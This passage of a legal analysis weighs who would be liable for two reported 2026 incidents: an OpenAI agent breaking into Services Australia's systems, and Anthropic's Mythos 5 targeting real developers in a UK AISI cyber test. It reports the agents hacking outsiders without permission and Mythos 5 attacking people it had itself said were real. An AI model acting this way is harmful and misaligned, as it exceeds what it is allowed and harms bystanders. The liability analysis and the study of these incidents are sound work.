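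Whether the model was on the market is less clear than in the Medicare case. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes Mythos 5 as "restricted", and Anthropic had customers for it. But AISI tested it without its cyber safeguards, a configuration nobody could buy. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the internet access was also deliberate, so the agent had not escaped from a sealed environment.

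Anthropic had trained the model and allowed a trusted tester to run it without safeguards. AISI chose the task, the tools and the internet connection, which makes it the integrator as well as the deployer. The people affected were volunteers and other outsiders who did not know a test was taking place.

British law is the natural starting point, because a British public body ran the agents. Other countries' laws may also apply, depending on where the maintainer and the computers were. People can sue a British government department for negligence much as they can sue a company, and AISI's report would help them. In it, AISI admits that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Some task descriptions also misled the agent into treating its task as impossible to complete within the rules.

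Anthropic made a similar admission in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which attributes this and earlier incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company had already described both tendencies in documents about its models, so it would have trouble arguing that nobody could have foreseen them.

All this is useful evidence of carelessness, but negligence also requires damage, and a maintainer's lost afternoon probably isn't enough. Data-protection law might offer a better claim, because the agent researched the project's maintainers and British law allows compensation for distress when an organisation misuses personal data. A court would still have to decide whether AISI was responsible for data it never intended to collect.

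### Intent in computer-crime law

Under Australia's criminal code, a person who causes unauthorised access to restricted data can go to prison for up to two years. Prosecutors could fairly easily show that someone at OpenAI caused the access, because the code requires only that a person's conduct substantially contributed to it. But they would also have to prove that the accused intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI's staff had asked for an answer from public statistics. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breaches were accidental.

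An Australian court can also attribute intent to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated an offence. A prosecutor would need evidence that OpenAI accepted break-ins as a normal part of training. The late email to Services Australia was a serious failure, but it is weak evidence of what anyone intended in June.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 leads to much the same result. To commit the basic offence, a person must intend to gain access and know that the access is unauthorised. A more serious offence covers people who are only reckless about damaging a computer, but they too must know that they have no permission. AISI's staff expected the agent to attack a simulated network that AISI controlled.

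Some scholars would let courts infer intent from an AI's own reasoning, but the British test suggests this could be difficult. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A court would therefore face conflicting evidence of intent, since the prosecution could quote these answers and the defence could quote the reasoning.

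An objective standard of care avoids this problem because it does not depend on what the model "believed". A careful person who could not tell whether a maintainer was real would have left the maintainer alone.

### What the other laws would make of the same facts

The EU's laws did not govern either incident, because the Australian agency and the British tester are both outside the EU. The table therefore shows whether each law would hold anyone responsible if the same events had happened where it applies.

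| Law | Medicare breach | British test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably no, because OpenAI used the model only for research and did not plan to release it | Partly, because the developer of a marketed model must manage systemic risk, though without serious harm it may have nothing to report |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No, because a public agency cannot claim and OpenAI had not supplied the model | No, because the maintainer suffered no injury, property damage or loss of data |
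| American product liability | No, because OpenAI had not distributed the model and nobody suffered injury or property damage | No, because nobody suffered injury or property damage |
| Platform law | No, because the model took the action itself and did not carry another person's information | No for AISI and Anthropic, because the agent wrote the material; GitHub, which only hosted it, could claim protection |
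| Export controls | No, because the agent's commands crossed a border but its weights did not | No, because the US restriction on foreign users of Mythos 5 had ended on 30 June |
| Weapons law | No, because a company was training a civilian model | No, because a science department was measuring a model's abilities and no armed force was acquiring a weapon |
| AI as an actor | Yes for attribution, because OpenAI ran the agent, but the agency would still have to prove fault and a loss that counts | Yes for attribution, because AISI ran the agent, but there is no obvious loss to compensate |

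The AI Act probably does not apply to the Medicare breach, because it excludes testing before release. That exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and the agent was working on the live internet. But the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and a training exercise for an experimental model does not fit that definition well. According to Jahangir, scientific advisers have called for stronger oversight of models that companies develop for internal use in Europe.

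The entry on export controls would have been different a few weeks earlier, while that restriction was in force. Accounts of the order mention no exception for allied governments, so it could have delayed a security test even though it was meant to protect security.

### Changing one fact at a time

Both incidents happened during testing and affected people who were not customers, and neither caused injury or damage to private property. Some variations on the Medicare case show that these facts do not all matter equally.

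Suppose OpenAI had already released the model and a customer had given it the same research task. The AI Act's duties for models would clearly apply, and Services Australia might also be able to sue the customer. The agency still couldn't claim under the Product Liability Directive, because it is a public body and its loss is commercial.

If Services Australia had instead hired the agent to analyse its own statistics, it could have claimed under the contract for staff time and repairs, unless the terms excluded them. This is the only change that helps with the agency's actual loss, and it has nothing to do with how dangerous the agent was. By contrast, the Product Liability Directive allows bystanders to claim as well as customers.

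The directive would probably not apply either if only the kind of loss were different. If an unreleased model running in California had destroyed a French pensioner's private photographs, OpenAI would still not have put the model on the EU market. Two of the three facts would therefore have to change for the directive to apply.

The British test came closer to producing such a claim than its outcome suggests. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. If the maintainer had accepted the code and it had destroyed the private files of 1,000 people, those people would have lost €200,000, assuming each had to spend €200 on restoring the files. In an EU country, they would look for a manufacturer to hold liable. AISI is a poor candidate because it was not running a business. Anthropic is a better one because a manufacturer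 remains responsible for changes it authorised, and Anthropic had authorised the removal of the safeguards. But Anthropic could reply that nobody is entitled to expect a model to be safe when a tester has removed its safeguards to see how dangerous it is. Both arguments are reasonable, and no court has had to choose between them.

### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered some of the losses the Product Liability Directive leaves out. Victims would still have had to prove fault under national law, but the proposal would have made this easier. Companies and public bodies could have used it as well as individuals.

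A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. The court would have presumed that a defendant who refused had breached the duty of care in question.

The proposal also made causation easier to prove. Suppose the home-care integrator carelessly failed to limit which computers its agent could reach, and the agent then crashed the supplier's computers. Normally the supplier must prove that proper limits would have prevented the crash. Under the proposal, the supplier would still have had to prove the carelessness and show that the agent's output caused the damage. But if the carelessness was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, the court would have presumed a causal link between them unless the integrator disproved it. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult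 to prove.

The proposal did not change which losses national law compensates. French law compensates pure economic loss in principle, so the supplier might have recovered its €900,000 there. German law usually does not compensate such losses when they result from simple carelessness, so the supplier's claim could have failed there even if it had proved everything.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement, and it did so later that year. Stanciuc links the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Both explanations can be true, since a proposal without enough support is easy to drop in the name of simplification.

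### The dispute in October 2026

The European Parliament returned to the argument on 22 October 2026, in a debate on global rules for AI. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and wanted the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, where everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. She wanted a liability act that also covers testing and development.

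Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who led Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, answered that Europe needs less regulation and already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which do not apply yet. According to Jahangir, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, also thinks the Act is sufficient to address the risks from autonomous agents.

Kokalari has a point about timing. Lawmakers cannot yet know how well the high-risk rules work, and companies would have to prepare for two changing sets of rules at once. But her answer is about prevention, while the Socialists and Greens were mostly talking about compensation. Victims could not claim compensation under the AI Act even if all of it were in force, and the Act may not cover a model like the one in the Medicare breach. Some members outside the left are also concerned. Axel Voss, a German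 member of Kokalari's political group, has criticised the Act's enforcement and is among the members who have pointed to gaps in the law.

Van Sparrentak's comparison has weaknesses too. A company that sells an exploding charger faces strict liability, whereas the withdrawn directive would have left victims to prove fault, so the comparison supports a stricter law than the one Agius Saliba wants to revive. It also works better for AI that someone has bought than for AI still being tested. The strongest argument for covering tests is that outsiders have no say in a developer's experiments and no practical way to protect themselves from them.

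Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a similar idea, according to Stanciuc. His framework would cover companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

### Strict liability for developers

Under strict liability, Services Australia would have to prove only that OpenAI's agent broke in and the loss this caused. It would not have to prove what a careful laboratory would have done in June 2026, on which the industry had not agreed. This seems fair in the Medicare case, because OpenAI alone chose the task and the safeguards and stood to gain from the training. But the law would need to cover unreleased models, public bodies and economic loss, or it would fail for the same reasons as the Product Liability Directive.

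Economic loss is the hardest part to include. An agent that disrupts one widely used service can cost thousands of businesses money, and a developer may be unable to predict or insure the total, so a cap on liability would help. In 2020 the European Parliament suggested strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some economic losses.

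The British test is a reason to be careful about always making the developer liable. If Anthropic had to pay for whatever its model did in someone else's test, it might refuse to let outsiders switch off the safeguards, and testers would then learn less about what the model can do. It would be better to make whoever runs an agent in a test strictly liable, if they control the safeguards and the internet connection. Under that rule, OpenAI would still be liable for the Medicare breach and AISI for its own test. The developer should remain liable if it hides a known danger from the tester.

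The same rule would work less well after release. A small care company may run the home-care agent, but it cannot inspect the software or absorb a loss of €1 million. For agents on the market, it makes more sense to hold the developer and the integrator liable.

### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance solves a different problem, which is that a liable company may have no money. Most countries require drivers to have it for this reason. It matters less for OpenAI, which can afford to compensate a government agency, than for a small integrator that could go bankrupt if held liable for a single overdose.

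A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes, so if OpenAI owes Services Australia nothing under Australian law, its insurer owes nothing either. A compensation fund that developers contribute to could pay even if no defendant is liable, but someone would have to decide which losses to compensate.

Insurance would also be difficult to price. AISI saw only a few events under specific conditions and says it cannot tell how likely they are elsewhere. Car insurers rely on data from millions of largely unrelated accidents, whereas one flaw in a widely used model could cause thousands of claims in the same week. Governments could deal with this by limiting the cover or guaranteeing the largest losses. A possible benefit is that insurers may demand better monitoring before they agree to cover a test, as they demand sprinklers in a warehouse.

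### Which incident each remedy would reach

This table again assumes that the law in question applies where the incident happened.

| Remedy | Medicare breach | British test |
|---|---|---|
| Fault liability with easier proof | Perhaps, if national law compensates the agency for staff time and repairs | No, because there is no obvious loss to claim |
| Strict liability for developers | Yes, if it covers unreleased models, public bodies and economic loss | It would make Anthropic the defendant, but with nothing to pay |
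| Strict liability for whoever runs the test | Yes, on the same conditions, because OpenAI ran the agent | It would make AISI the defendant, but with nothing to pay |
| Compulsory insurance alone | No, because the insurer pays only what OpenAI owes | No, because AISI owes nothing |
| A duty to report break-ins | Yes, because OpenAI would have had to notify the agency promptly | Yes, though AISI contacted affected parties without one |

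Easier proof would have made little difference in the Medicare case, because OpenAI admitted what its model had done. Services Australia's problem was that it didn't know the incident had happened. Australia's data-breach law requires organisations to report leaks only of personal information they hold themselves, so it doesn't require a company to report that its agent broke into someone else's computer.

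Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said there that his company would report such a breach "within a matter of days or sooner", according to Pearlman. A reporting duty would be less burdensome than the other remedies, but it can apply only once the developer knows about the breach. OpenAI took 83 days to notify Services Australia, including 29 days after its security team had recorded the incident. A strict deadline could have removed most of those 29 days, but only better monitoring could have shortened the first 54.
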